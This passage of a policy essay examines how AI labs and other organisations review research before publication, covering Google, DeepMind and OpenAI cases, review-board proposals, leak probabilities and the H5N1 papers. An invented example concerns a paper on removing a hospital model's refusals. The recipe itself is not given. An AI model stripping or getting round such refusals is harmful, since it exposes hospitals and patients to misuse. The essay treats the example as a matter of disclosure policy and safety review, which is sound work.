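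Only part of this applies to AI labs. These universities weren't selling the treatments in question, whereas a lab usually sells the model it is announcing, so its staff have more to gain from a flattering description. On the other hand, a company's lawyers may restrain claims that a university would let pass. The main limitation is that the studies measure how press officers describe work that will be published anyway, not whether anyone pushed to publish a dangerous paper because it would make news. The most useful finding for AI labs is that news stories tend to repeat what is in the press release, so journalists can't be relied on to correct a lab that overstates what its model can do or how frightening it is.

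### Google's "sensitive topics" review

The evidence for the opposite pressure, towards silence, comes from individual cases, and Google's is the best documented. In December 2020, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* reported that the company had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics" to its existing checks for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Insurance Journal carried the full report as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). On internal webpages, Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list also included the oil industry, China, recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services. Three current employees said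 the policy had begun in June.

Reuters described changes to three papers:

- One concerned systems that recommend content, like those on YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft had mentioned YouTube and raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. The authors removed all references to Google products, and the published version said that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness.
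- Another concerned the understanding of foreign languages. After a request from company reviewers, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.
- The last showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. The authors took out a passage on how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law, and Google published the rest.

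For the first paper, Reuters saw a draft and heard internal correspondence read aloud. The accounts of the Google Translate change and of the deleted legal passage each came from one unnamed person. Four staff researchers said they believed Google was starting to interfere with studies of technological harm, and Reuters named one of them, the senior scientist Margaret Mitchell. Google declined to comment.

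The first two papers were restricted for reputational reasons, and the third mainly because of legal exposure. Only the third had an obvious hazard, because someone looking for personal data could learn from it that models leak such data. That finding stayed in the paper. The reviewers objected to the passage explaining how the leak might get a company into legal trouble.

That same month Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who led its AI ethics team with Mitchell. Gebru said the company had fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on the harms of language models, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said her paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them, and that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's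 paper had gone through the new review. According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, Google employees later wrote that the company had approved the paper internally before objecting to it.

Dean's figure puts the three papers in context, but it doesn't show how often reviewers intervened. Reuters reported "at least" three cases, and authors who avoided a sensitive topic from the start would have left no altered draft to find.

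### Protecting a commercial lead

Google's next restrictions had a more openly commercial purpose. In 2023 the company told researchers that they could release AI papers only after it had had a chance to use the findings in its products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* attributes this to a Washington Post report based on unnamed people familiar with the meeting where Google announced the change. One reason was concern that Google's published research had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. The delay has no fixed length, unlike an embargo, because it depends on how quickly the company turns a finding into a product.

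Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a different reason for his company's growing secrecy. He told The Verge that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, because AI would eventually become too powerful for open release to make sense. He may well have meant it, but OpenAI was competing with Google at the time, and a company worried about hazards would have withheld much of the same work as a company worried about competitors. Crootof's pretext problem therefore applies here, even though there is no evidence of bad faith.

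The Financial Times reported on 1 April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules again. It cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, adds that some papers faced a six-month embargo and that researchers needed several approvals to publish. Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that would help competitors or show weaknesses in its Gemini model relative to rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work exposing weaknesses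 in OpenAI's models.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. It said it was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community, according to Nolan's paraphrase in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

DeepMind imposed the embargoes for competitive reasons, and its reluctance to show Gemini's weaknesses was partly about reputation. It is less clear how much this case shows about communications staff, because ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* attributes the embargoes to DeepMind's management. A research executive worried about OpenAI could have imposed the same rules without consulting a press officer.

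The policy may have hurt recruitment, as Hertzmann predicted when he argued that labs need to publish in order to recruit. According to figures Nolan reports from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks the careers of AI researchers, DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder said that the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules, but current and former staff blamed rivals' pay offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

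### OpenAI's researchers and their reviewers

A chief executive can also put direct pressure on publications. Before OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023, he had rebuked board member Helen Toner, on reputational grounds, over an AI safety paper she had co-written. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, says the paper implicitly criticised the company. Because Toner sat on the board that supervised Altman, she was far better placed to withstand his displeasure than a junior researcher would have been.

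Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance research at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. In an August 2024 interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most valuable work). He also said the company's "communications and lobbying wings" had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

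Kokotajlo spoke under his own name and had been in a position to know. But he was by then a prominent critic of the company, and the interview includes no example of a paper that these staff had blocked or changed. OpenAI did not respond before publication. In a statement added the next day, it said it was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about risks crucial. The statement did not address the claim about publishing.

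The reason here has to be inferred, but it was most likely concern for reputation, along with a related lobbying motive. In August 2024, OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety requirements on the most powerful models. Supporters of such a bill would welcome a paper by OpenAI's own staff on how dangerous those models might become.

Two months later Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for AGI, made a milder version of the complaint when he left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes him as saying that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its output "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything important to him. His account suggests that many reviewers each had some objection, and it doesn't single out any department. He left on good terms.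 Altman had commented on a draft of his announcement, and OpenAI said it was excited to follow his independent research.

The last case concerns a group of economists who reported to Brundage until he left, and then to Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four unnamed sources, that the company had grown reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as job losses. According to Gizmodo's retelling, at least two employees had left over the issue. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left that September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Wired's sources said that in his farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

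Chatterji reportedly answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert in damage control. Chatterji's team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The finding may be sound, and one favourable result can't show that the team suppressed unfavourable ones.

OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the scope of the team's work, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also wrote to staff after Cunningham left. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, an extract from a Futurism story, reports his view that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects". That is a defensible aim for a company whose products cause the disruption being studied, but it also gives managers an acceptable reason to delay a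 negative finding until they have something positive to announce with it.

If the sources are right, the reason was again reputation, along with the company's political interests. An estimate of how many jobs AI might replace can alarm people and invite regulation, but nobody could use it as a weapon.

### Four ways of managing evidence of risk

In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to distinguish four kinds of practice that can keep evidence of risk from people who need it.

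| Practice | What it involves | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Information generation | Influencing what research people do, and how | Google asked researchers to consult its lawyers and press staff before starting on a sensitive topic |
| Information visibility | Controlling what people inside and outside the company learn | DeepMind reportedly held back work showing Gemini's weaknesses |
| Perceived credibility | Shaping how people interpret and trust evidence | A Google manager asked for a "positive tone" |
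| Information acknowledgment | Avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk | Authors at Google deleted the legal risks of a model that leaks its training data |

Google's review in 2020 fits all four descriptions. The complaint about OpenAI's economists fits the first two, because a team drifting towards advocacy will choose different questions and publish fewer of the answers. Kokotajlo's account suggests a problem of visibility but is too general to classify with confidence.

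Much of what DeepMind did falls outside the scheme. A six-month embargo on a better training method keeps a valuable technique from competitors without necessarily concealing any risk. The scheme also doesn't cover the error of publishing something a lab should withhold. If communications staff pressed a lab to announce a dangerous result because it would make headlines, they would be spreading information about risk, which fits none of the four categories.

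Honest criticism can also look the same as manipulation. When Dean said that Gebru's paper ignored efforts to reduce the harms it described, he was shaping how people judged her evidence. But if the paper did leave out relevant work, any competent reviewer should have pointed that out. Telling the two apart would require reading the paper and knowing whether Google demanded the same completeness from papers that praised its products.

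*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that tobacco companies hid evidence of harm and made fraudulent claims about safety for about fifty years, and argues that AI developers will face similar incentives. The incentives may be similar, but nothing in the four cases amounts to fraud or to decades of concealed data on deaths. The cases show that reputation and competition influence what AI companies publish, and that communications, policy and legal staff sometimes apply the pressure. They don't show that these staff misjudge whether information is dangerous, since in none of them did a press officer approve a paper that later helped an attacker, or suppress one after wrongly deciding that it would.

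Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of policy that might help, including whistleblower protection, limits on confidentiality and outside risk assessment. They also suggest expanding legal privileges, which could matter where a company's lawyers discourage frank research into risks because they fear a court will read it.

### Why a lab should consult them

A lab should involve its communications, policy and legal staff in reviewing papers. The third Google paper raised questions of copyright and privacy law, which machine learning researchers seldom have the training to answer. If a paper is going to include examples of personal data that a model has leaked, someone should check whether publishing them would break the law or harm the people concerned. A lawyer may also know that a contract restricts what the company can say about a dataset.

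Communications staff can make a paper more or less accurate. Many press officers welcomed the study of British universities, and press releases overstated causes less often after it appeared. Nine press offices later took part in a randomised trial that tested more cautious wording on real press releases (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, *Claims of causality in health news*, 2019). A good press officer asks authors what they mean by a claim and whether they can support it, and may be the first non-specialist to ask.

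If DeepMind's researchers find a flaw in an OpenAI model, publishing immediately would give attackers a way to exploit it before OpenAI could fix it. Legal and policy staff usually have the contacts to warn the other company privately and agree on a publication date. This could justify delaying some of the work on OpenAI's weaknesses that DeepMind reportedly held back. It would not justify withholding the work indefinitely, or suppressing a comparison that only showed one product performing worse than another.

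These staff also have practice predicting how a result will be read, which researchers often lack. Marcus Hutter, a DeepMind researcher who also held a university post, co-wrote a paper of thought experiments about a hypothetical superintelligent AI. Vice covered it under a headline about a DeepMind researcher predicting the end of humanity. DeepMind asked Vice to remove the company's name, saying that Hutter had done the work only in his university role and that the paper listed his DeepMind affiliation in error. A press officer who had seen the draft could have raised both the affiliation and the likely headline, but might also have urged Hutter to drop the subject. DeepMind would not tell Vice whether it agreed with the paper. By August 2026 the company was more open about the topic, and its chief AI readiness officer, Lila Ibrahim, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of AI causing human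 extinction was "not zero".

Communications staff who are good at predicting headlines can help judge how much attention a paper will draw and from whom, which is one part of its hazard. That skill doesn't help much in judging whether an attacker could make the method work, so a lab that relied on its press office for that would be asking the wrong people, however honest they were.

### Advice and veto

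The invented paper on hospital software shows why it matters whether these staff advise or decide. The communications office expects headlines about an 83 percent failure rate. As an adviser, it could point out that readers will think the product fails 83 percent of the time in normal use, when the figure describes what happens after an attacker has retrained the model. The authors would add a sentence of explanation, and hospitals would get a clearer warning. If the office holds a veto, the easiest way for it to prevent bad headlines is to remove the number.

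Each additional veto also makes a paper more likely to be blocked. Suppose five departments must each approve a paper, and each would independently object to one paper in ten. Together they would block 41 percent of papers. Real objections overlap, so the true figure would be lower. When every department has a veto, the most cautious one decides, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, where the least cautious of several teams decides for everyone. If the departments only advise, whoever makes the decision can weigh a mild worry in the press office against the value of the paper.

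In practice, it can be hard to tell advice from a veto. Reuters described Google's reviewers as making requests, but an author who has exchanged 100 emails and wants to publish before a competitor will agree to many changes. A reviewer who can delay a paper indefinitely can block it without any formal power to do so. Review is advisory only if the reviewer has a deadline and the authors can decline a suggestion and still publish.

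Lawyers have the best claim to a veto, because a company can't let its researchers break the law. That veto can be limited to passages that would break a rule the lawyer can name, such as one against disclosing a patient's records. If the lawyer's concern is that a passage might be awkward in a future lawsuit, someone else should weigh that risk against the public's interest in knowing.

None of this would help much if the research team answers to the policy department, as OpenAI's economists reportedly did. The person who sets the team's priorities, and perhaps its budget, is then also responsible for the company's standing with governments. Economists who understand this may never propose a study that would embarrass the company, so nobody would need to veto it.

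## Internal review boards separate from the authors

If lawyers and press officers only advise, someone else has to judge how dangerous a paper is. The authors are poorly placed to do this alone because they gain from publishing. A lab can instead ask safety and security staff who had no part in the research to judge the paper. Wasil and colleagues propose a standing committee of such staff, called a Catastrophic Risk Review Board.

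### How the board would work

Wasil and colleagues propose that the board include at least one member from each of three teams: technical safety, which works on making models behave as intended; governance, which studies long-term policy; and security, which guards against attacks and theft. They chose these teams because their members' jobs already involve thinking about threats. In 2023 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each had all three. A lab with an existing approval process could add these people to it instead of starting a new committee, and the board could consult outsiders when it lacked expertise.

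In their worked example, five volunteers from these teams review a paper in the following steps:

1. The authors send the board their paper before publishing it.
2. The members read the abstract, skim the relevant parts and decide whether the paper needs a review at all. In many cases the abstract should settle this.
3. If it does need one, they read the whole paper and consider what might follow from sharing it, both soon and in the long run.
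4. They write a report that recommends publishing, withholding, or publishing in a modified form, for example without certain details of how the team trained a model.
5. They discuss the report with the lab's leaders.

The proposal does not set a deadline but gives two weeks as an example. The board would also review model releases and any other important decision to share information.

Before a major decision, the researchers would answer a ten-item questionnaire for the lab's leaders, and the board could use the answers too. The researchers would describe how their work could do harm and whether it would speed up competition between labs. They would predict how the public will react and consider what would happen if every lab released work of this kind. They would also state the benefits they expect, whether a narrower release would provide most of them, and whether they have consulted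 outsiders or had colleagues challenge the publication plan. Finally, they would propose what to release, to whom, when, how and why, including how to prevent leaks.

In one question on the form, the authors suppose that the release has caused great harm and explain what might have happened. If their explanation is even somewhat plausible, they should consider releasing the work differently. The form's suggested threshold for a catastrophe is 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

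Wasil and colleagues took the idea of a checklist from aviation and surgery. They cite reviews which found that hospital checklists can help staff notice risks, improve communication and reduce fatal complications. They accept that navigating AI risk is less straightforward. Nobody can look up whether a paper will help a reckless competitor in the way a surgical team can check that it has the right patient. They also warn that researchers may fill in the checklist as a formality, or use it to justify a decision they have already made. The short, hurried impact statements that many authors wrote for NeurIPS suggest that this risk is serious.

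### The hospital paper before the board

In the invented example of the hospital software paper, the authors might send the board a draft that includes the appendix, which gives the success rates and the recipe for removing the model's refusals.

The abstract describes a cheap attack on a product already in use, so the five members decide on a full review and ask for the questionnaire. For its disaster story, the authors imagine a criminal group following the appendix and shutting down several hospital chains at once. The losses could plausibly exceed $1 billion, so the authors have to consider alternatives to publishing everything. The questions about competition matter less here, because a method for removing refusals doesn't help anyone build a stronger model. The authors answer that if every lab published work like this, hospitals could compare products, but criminals would acquire a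 collection of attack instructions.

The security member tries the recipe on a test copy of the model and gets it to work in an afternoon. The governance member points out that hospitals can't make a sensible decision about the product without the success rates. Like the security reviewer in the first version of the story, the board recommends publishing the rates and holding back the recipe until there is a fix.

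The lab's leaders may accept this. They may also remove the success rates to avoid bad headlines, then tell anyone who asks that the paper went through a safety review. An advisory board couldn't stop them. It might even suggest the cut, because Wasil and colleagues want it to consider the company's interests as well as catastrophic risks. This recreates Crootof's pretext problem, because a board that weighs both can recommend a cut for commercial reasons while outsiders assume from its name that public safety was the only issue.

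The board may also not be independent of the paper's authors. They are safety researchers, so the board's safety seat could belong to someone on their team, or even to their manager. Wasil and colleagues don't propose a rule for such cases. For this paper, the lab could replace that member with a safety researcher who neither worked on it nor reports to anyone who did.

### Reviewers on the lab's payroll

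Even with that rule, the board would be independent of the authors but not of the company. Its regular members are all employees, and each lab would choose whether its board's rulings were binding or advisory.

Wasil and colleagues foresee that board members may fear retaliation. A member who knows that the lab's leaders are excited about a paper or a model may believe, correctly or not, that opposing it will damage her career. The main safeguard they propose is that leaders should visibly support the board, take its decisions seriously and discuss disagreements openly. A member's protection would then depend on the goodwill of the people she fears. Wasil and colleagues also suggest research into anonymous reporting of risks. Anonymity might help an ordinary employee, but if a board has one member from each of three teams, a manager could easily guess who had objected.

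Reviewers can also face pressure against publication. The lab's leaders might not want the hospital paper published, so a reviewer would take a greater personal risk by insisting on publishing the success rates than by recommending that the lab publish nothing.

Making the board's rulings binding would solve only part of this. If managers can still choose the members, they may replace someone who blocks a paper they like. And a binding ruling may be only a veto, which could stop a dangerous paper but couldn't make the company publish a warning about its own product.

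Employees at Google DeepMind described this kind of fear in the autumn of 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*, some researchers in Britain objected to a contract clause that barred them from criticising the company for life. The research engineer Sofia Liguori, who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that people were "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk". A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November Google said new contracts no longer included the part that applied after employment, but existing contracts did not change.

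The dispute was about public criticism, not the review of papers, and Google said staff could raise concerns with senior leaders internally. British law also voids such a clause where it would prevent certain disclosures in the public interest, such as those about a danger to health and safety. But a reviewer who thought managers had suppressed her recommendation might not know whether the law covered her case, and she would have to risk her job to find out.

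### Procedures that organisations have described

Several organisations have published accounts of how they make these decisions. In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (2022), Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues describe the Institutional Review Committee at DeepMind, where they worked. Conjecture, a start-up that works on AI safety, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in 2022. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has posted an undated description of its norms. The Meselson Center at RAND, an American policy research organisation, studies biological threats, including those involving AI. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues set out a procedure for the centre's own research.

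| Procedure | Who decides | On what grounds | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee | The committee evaluates papers and endorses releases, but its account doesn't say who has the final word | Benefits and harms to society | None mentioned |
| Conjecture | A coordinator and the project lead set the level of secrecy; going public takes all project members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders | Whether the information would speed up the development of AGI | Anyone may propose a different level, but there is no separate appeal |
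| Apollo Research | The director, after consulting whoever proposed the project | Misuse and faster AI progress, against the benefits of sharing | None mentioned |
| RAND's Meselson Center | The centre's leaders, who may convene a review board for advice | Likelihood and severity of misuse, against benefits | None mentioned, though it recommends feedback channels for researchers |

Conjecture separated hazard from reputation most clearly. Its policy covered only information that could advance AI capabilities and explicitly excluded "PR hazards" and "reputational hazards", so an employee could point to the text if a manager used the policy to suppress an embarrassing result. But the policy defined this information broadly. It included code and techniques for training networks faster, and even the fact that Conjecture was interested in a technique someone else had already published, because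 that news could draw attention to the technique.

Conjecture's coordinator was its leader, Connor Leahy, who as a student had replicated GPT-2 and decided not to release it. He had access to every secret project. The penalty for deliberately leaking a secret was dismissal. Leahy judged whether a leak was deliberate, but a deputy would judge the case if Leahy was the suspect. Conjecture planned to give outsiders a real say in publication and named four AI safety researchers it had in mind, but had not confirmed any of them when it released the policy. Even with outsiders involved, any project member could have kept the project's results private by refusing to agree.

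At RAND's centre, the authors begin the assessment. The head of a project fills in a short form when proposing it, answers a longer one within eight weeks of the start and no later than the midpoint, and repeats both at the end. The two forms have 26 questions in total, and Atanda and colleagues expect most teams to need less than 30 minutes for the first and about an hour for the second. The opening question asks whether the work is likely to create an information hazard, and a project head who answers "no" skips the rest of that form. This saves time on harmless projects, but it also lets an author who hasn't thought about misuse end the assessment with one answer, unless the centre's leaders disagree.

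The same procedure allows for a review board of staff and outside experts, but the leaders decide when to convene it and don't have to follow its advice. Atanda and colleagues call the board independent but state that "all decisions remain internal to the Center". Outside experts on such a board can offer knowledge that the staff lack, but they can't protect a researcher whose paper the leaders want to suppress.

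DeepMind's account is useful because it describes a real decision. The company's committee met every two weeks to consider projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included ethicists, engineers and policy staff as well as specialists in machine learning, safety and security. The committee reviewed AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind was concerned that someone might use it to cause harm, so it consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biology, biosecurity and human rights.

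The experts mostly pushed DeepMind towards openness. They persuaded it that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because so many practical obstacles remained. DeepMind had also considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but they convinced it to include them with clear labels. The committee then endorsed two papers in the journal *Nature*, open code and a free public database, which by September 2022 held more than 200 million predicted structures. At that time, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues knew of no misuse.

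The AlphaFold case suggests that consulting widely can correct a lab's excessive caution. It is weak evidence that the committee could resist the company, because publication was good for both science and DeepMind's reputation. The account also comes from DeepMind's staff, who had reason to choose a case that went well. A better test would be a case where the committee wanted to publish a paper exposing a weakness in a Google product and the company did not.

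Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these procedures still operate in 2026. The Next Web (2023) described DeepMind's committee as active in June 2023, after DeepMind had merged with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group. DeepMind has since introduced the stricter publication rules that the Financial Times reported in 2025. According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the six-month embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. According to Joshua Berkowitz's summary, DeepMind responded that researchers learned early under the new rules which work they could publish, which prevented wasted effort.

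It is unclear whether the review committee helps apply those rules. If commercial managers apply them, the committee could keep meeting every fortnight but have little influence over which papers are published.

Less evidence is available about OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023 Wasil and colleagues knew of no major lab that had disclosed an internal information policy like Conjecture's. They noted Anthropic's statement that it rarely published research on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. That gives a reason for withholding papers but doesn't identify who decides. Much of the later evidence about OpenAI's review comes from former employees such as Brundage. None of this establishes who at either company can stop a paper today.

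### How many papers a board can read

Wasil and colleagues expected the work to be manageable. OpenAI's website listed 18 publications for 2022, many of them irrelevant to catastrophic risk. The researchers estimated that a board would choose only 3 to 10 decisions for full review, including decisions about releasing models. Board members could control their workload because they would decide which papers to review beyond the abstract.

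The estimate suited a small lab. According to Berkowitz, DeepMind said in 2025 that it still published hundreds of papers a year. If the number were 300, a committee meeting every two weeks would have to review about 12 papers each time, on top of projects and collaborations.

AI systems that write papers could increase the load much further. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*), 40 times as many documents as it listed for all of 2022. If a board sent the same proportion to full review as in the original estimate, between 17 and 56 percent, it would have to review between 120 and 401 of them. If each review took five people one day, the board would need about 600 to 2,000 person-days, or roughly three to nine people working full time for a year.

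That proportion is almost certainly too high for mathematics. Few theorems could help anyone cause a catastrophe, though a fast method for factoring large numbers would threaten widely used encryption. If only 1 percent of the manuscripts needed a full review, the board would have about seven to read, which is within the range that Wasil and colleagues expected. Finding them would be harder. If all five members spent ten minutes on each abstract, each member would need 120 hours, or three full working weeks, and would miss a two-week deadline. If they divided the abstracts, each would need 24 hours, but only one person would read each abstract, and that person might lack the relevant expertise.

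Sampling would not solve the problem. If the board read a random tenth of the 722 papers and seven of the 722 were dangerous, it would miss all seven about 48 percent of the time. A lab could use another AI model to screen the abstracts, but the board would have to check how often that model missed a dangerous paper.

The questionnaire also relies on researchers who know the work well enough to answer it. Someone who received several hundred finished proofs from a model last week may know little more about most of them than the reviewer does. Some of the risk also comes from the release as a whole. Competitors can infer from hundreds of new results how capable an unreleased model is, which may speed up the race between labs even if every theorem is harmless. A board should answer the questions about competition and public reaction once for the entire collection, and review individually only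 the papers with a plausible harmful use.

### Reviewers who undervalue publication

A review board can make bad decisions even if it reads every paper carefully. Its members don't share the author's reasons for wanting to publish, and they have their own incentives to withhold. If a paper they approved helps a criminal, colleagues will ask why they let it through, but if it proves useful, the authors get the credit. Hardly anyone will learn what the public lost when the board withholds a useful paper.

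Suppose a paper has a public benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 5, so the lab should publish it. A reviewer who counts all of the harm but only a fifth of the benefit compares a benefit of 2 with a harm of 5 and recommends withholding the paper. She would recommend withholding any paper with this benefit and an expected harm above 2, although the lab should withhold only those with an expected harm above 10.

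In the earlier example, the chance of misuse that justified withholding a paper was 1 percent for society and 3 percent for the biased author. For this reviewer it would be 0.2 percent. Letting the reviewer decide instead of the author would stop the wrongful publication of papers with a chance of misuse between 1 and 3 percent, but it would also suppress every paper with a chance between 0.2 and 1 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many papers fall in each range, which nobody has measured.

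The questionnaire may encourage this bias. Only one of its ten questions asks directly about the benefits of disclosure, and none asks who would suffer if the work stayed private. The form that Atanda and colleagues designed is better in this respect because it requires authors to describe how the information could help people counter the harm they have identified, and what unrelated benefits the world would lose if the centre restricted it.

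Atanda and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with their scoring method. The centre scores the likelihood of misuse and its consequences from 1 to 5, then looks up the recommendation for that pair of scores on a grid. With a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2, for example, a team would publish its results without the methods or sensitive data. But the lowest likelihood score can cover both a 1 percent chance and a 0.01 percent chance. For a harm of 1,000, the expected harm is 10 in the first case and only 0.1 in the second. A severe but extremely unlikely threat can therefore end up in the intermediate group, and the public would lose the methods for very little gain in safety. Atanda and colleagues recommend more careful calculations for that corner of the grid.

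Default rules can also favor secrecy. Apollo Research starts every project as secret, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to open it up, and errs towards caution in unclear cases. It also promises to actively try to publish whatever it considers safe, because other labs can use its tools and critics can find its mistakes. At Conjecture, anyone could ask to make a new project secret, and Leahy had to justify refusing. Making a project public required the consent of everyone in it and outside approval.

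A board's voting rule can matter as much as its members' attitudes. On a board of five, each member might independently have a 20 percent chance of mistaking a safe paper for a dangerous one. The board would then block 67 percent of safe papers if one objection is enough to block publication, but only about 6 percent if blocking takes a majority. Majority voting is only slightly worse at stopping dangerous papers in this example. If each member has an 80 percent chance of recognising a dangerous paper, a majority will stop 94 percent of them, while a single veto would stop nearly all.

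Real reviewers do not err independently. Three people from safety, governance and security teams may read the same warnings and worry about the same scenarios, so a majority vote may correct far fewer errors than these figures imply. A lab could add someone who understands what the paper would do for its users. For the hospital paper, that might be someone who has run a hospital's computer systems and can say how useful the success rates would be to her. A lab could also ask one member to make the best case for publication before the others vote, as security teams ask a colleague to play the attacker.

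### More readers, more leaks

Consulting more people improves a review, but each of them could leak the contents of a paper that the lab later decides to withhold. If each of *n* people independently keeps the secret with probability *r*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − *r*ⁿ. The table shows this chance for three values of *r*.

| People who know | Each 99.5% reliable | Each 99% reliable | Each 95% reliable |
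|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 5% | 23% |
| 30 | 14% | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% | 99% |

Wasil and colleagues give a 60 percent chance of a leak among 100 people who are each 99.5 percent reliable. This is a slip, because about 60 percent is the chance that none of them leaks. Conjecture made the same calculation for 30 people, roughly the size of a small company, and concluded that secrets shared with everyone would get out.

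A leak does the most harm when the paper is dangerous. In the original example, the paper has a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 20, so publishing it leaves society worse off by 10. Suppose that a board would always catch such a paper, and that a leak would cause the full expected harm of 20 without any of the benefit. Five reviewers would add an expected harm of 0.5, so the review would be worthwhile if the authors would have published more than one such paper in 20 without it. If the lab circulated the draft to 100 people, the added expected harm would rise to almost 8, and the review would be worthwhile only if the authors would have published more than about eight in ten.

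These figures assume that people leak independently, which is unlikely. One badly protected shared folder can expose a draft to thousands of people who never promised to keep it secret. Members of a standing board also see every sensitive paper, so one careless member could reveal a year's worth of them. Conjecture tried to limit such damage by keeping a list of who knew about each secret project and sharing information in conversation instead of in writing. Ideally, its staff would not know how many secret projects existed.

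That degree of secrecy makes the review harder to check. Colleagues who don't know that a project exists can't tell the board that it has misunderstood the risk, or that a hospital needs the result. A lab can still keep the number of readers small by, for example, giving the full draft to five reviewers and telling the rest of the staff only its general subject and that it is under review. An employee who knows something relevant could then approach the board, which could show her only the passage she needs to see.

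## What biology's review boards show about independent publication decisions

The members of an internal review board still work for the lab, even if they had no part in the paper. Biology has a well-documented attempt at more independent review. In 2011 and 2012, the US government asked a board of outside experts whether two finished papers on bird flu were too dangerous to publish in full. The board changed its answer between December and March, and one of its members accused officials of arranging the change.

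### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but many scientists feared it could evolve to spread more easily. Two teams made laboratory versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread in humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had funded both teams.

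In the autumn of 2011 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to assess the manuscripts. Its outside experts advise federal departments, including the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which NIH is part of. NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. HHS agreed and passed these "non-binding recommendations" on to the authors and editors, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). In its later *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*, NSABB called its advice unprecedented.

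The journals signalled that they would comply if someone found a way to give the missing details to scientists with a legitimate need for them. In January, 39 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 experts together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They agreed to extend the pause and postpone publication, but most wanted the journals to publish both papers in full eventually. They thought it would take too long to set up a way of sharing the deleted details. According to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), only NSABB chair Paul Keim and Anthony Fauci, the director of NIH's institute for infectious diseases, opposed full publication.

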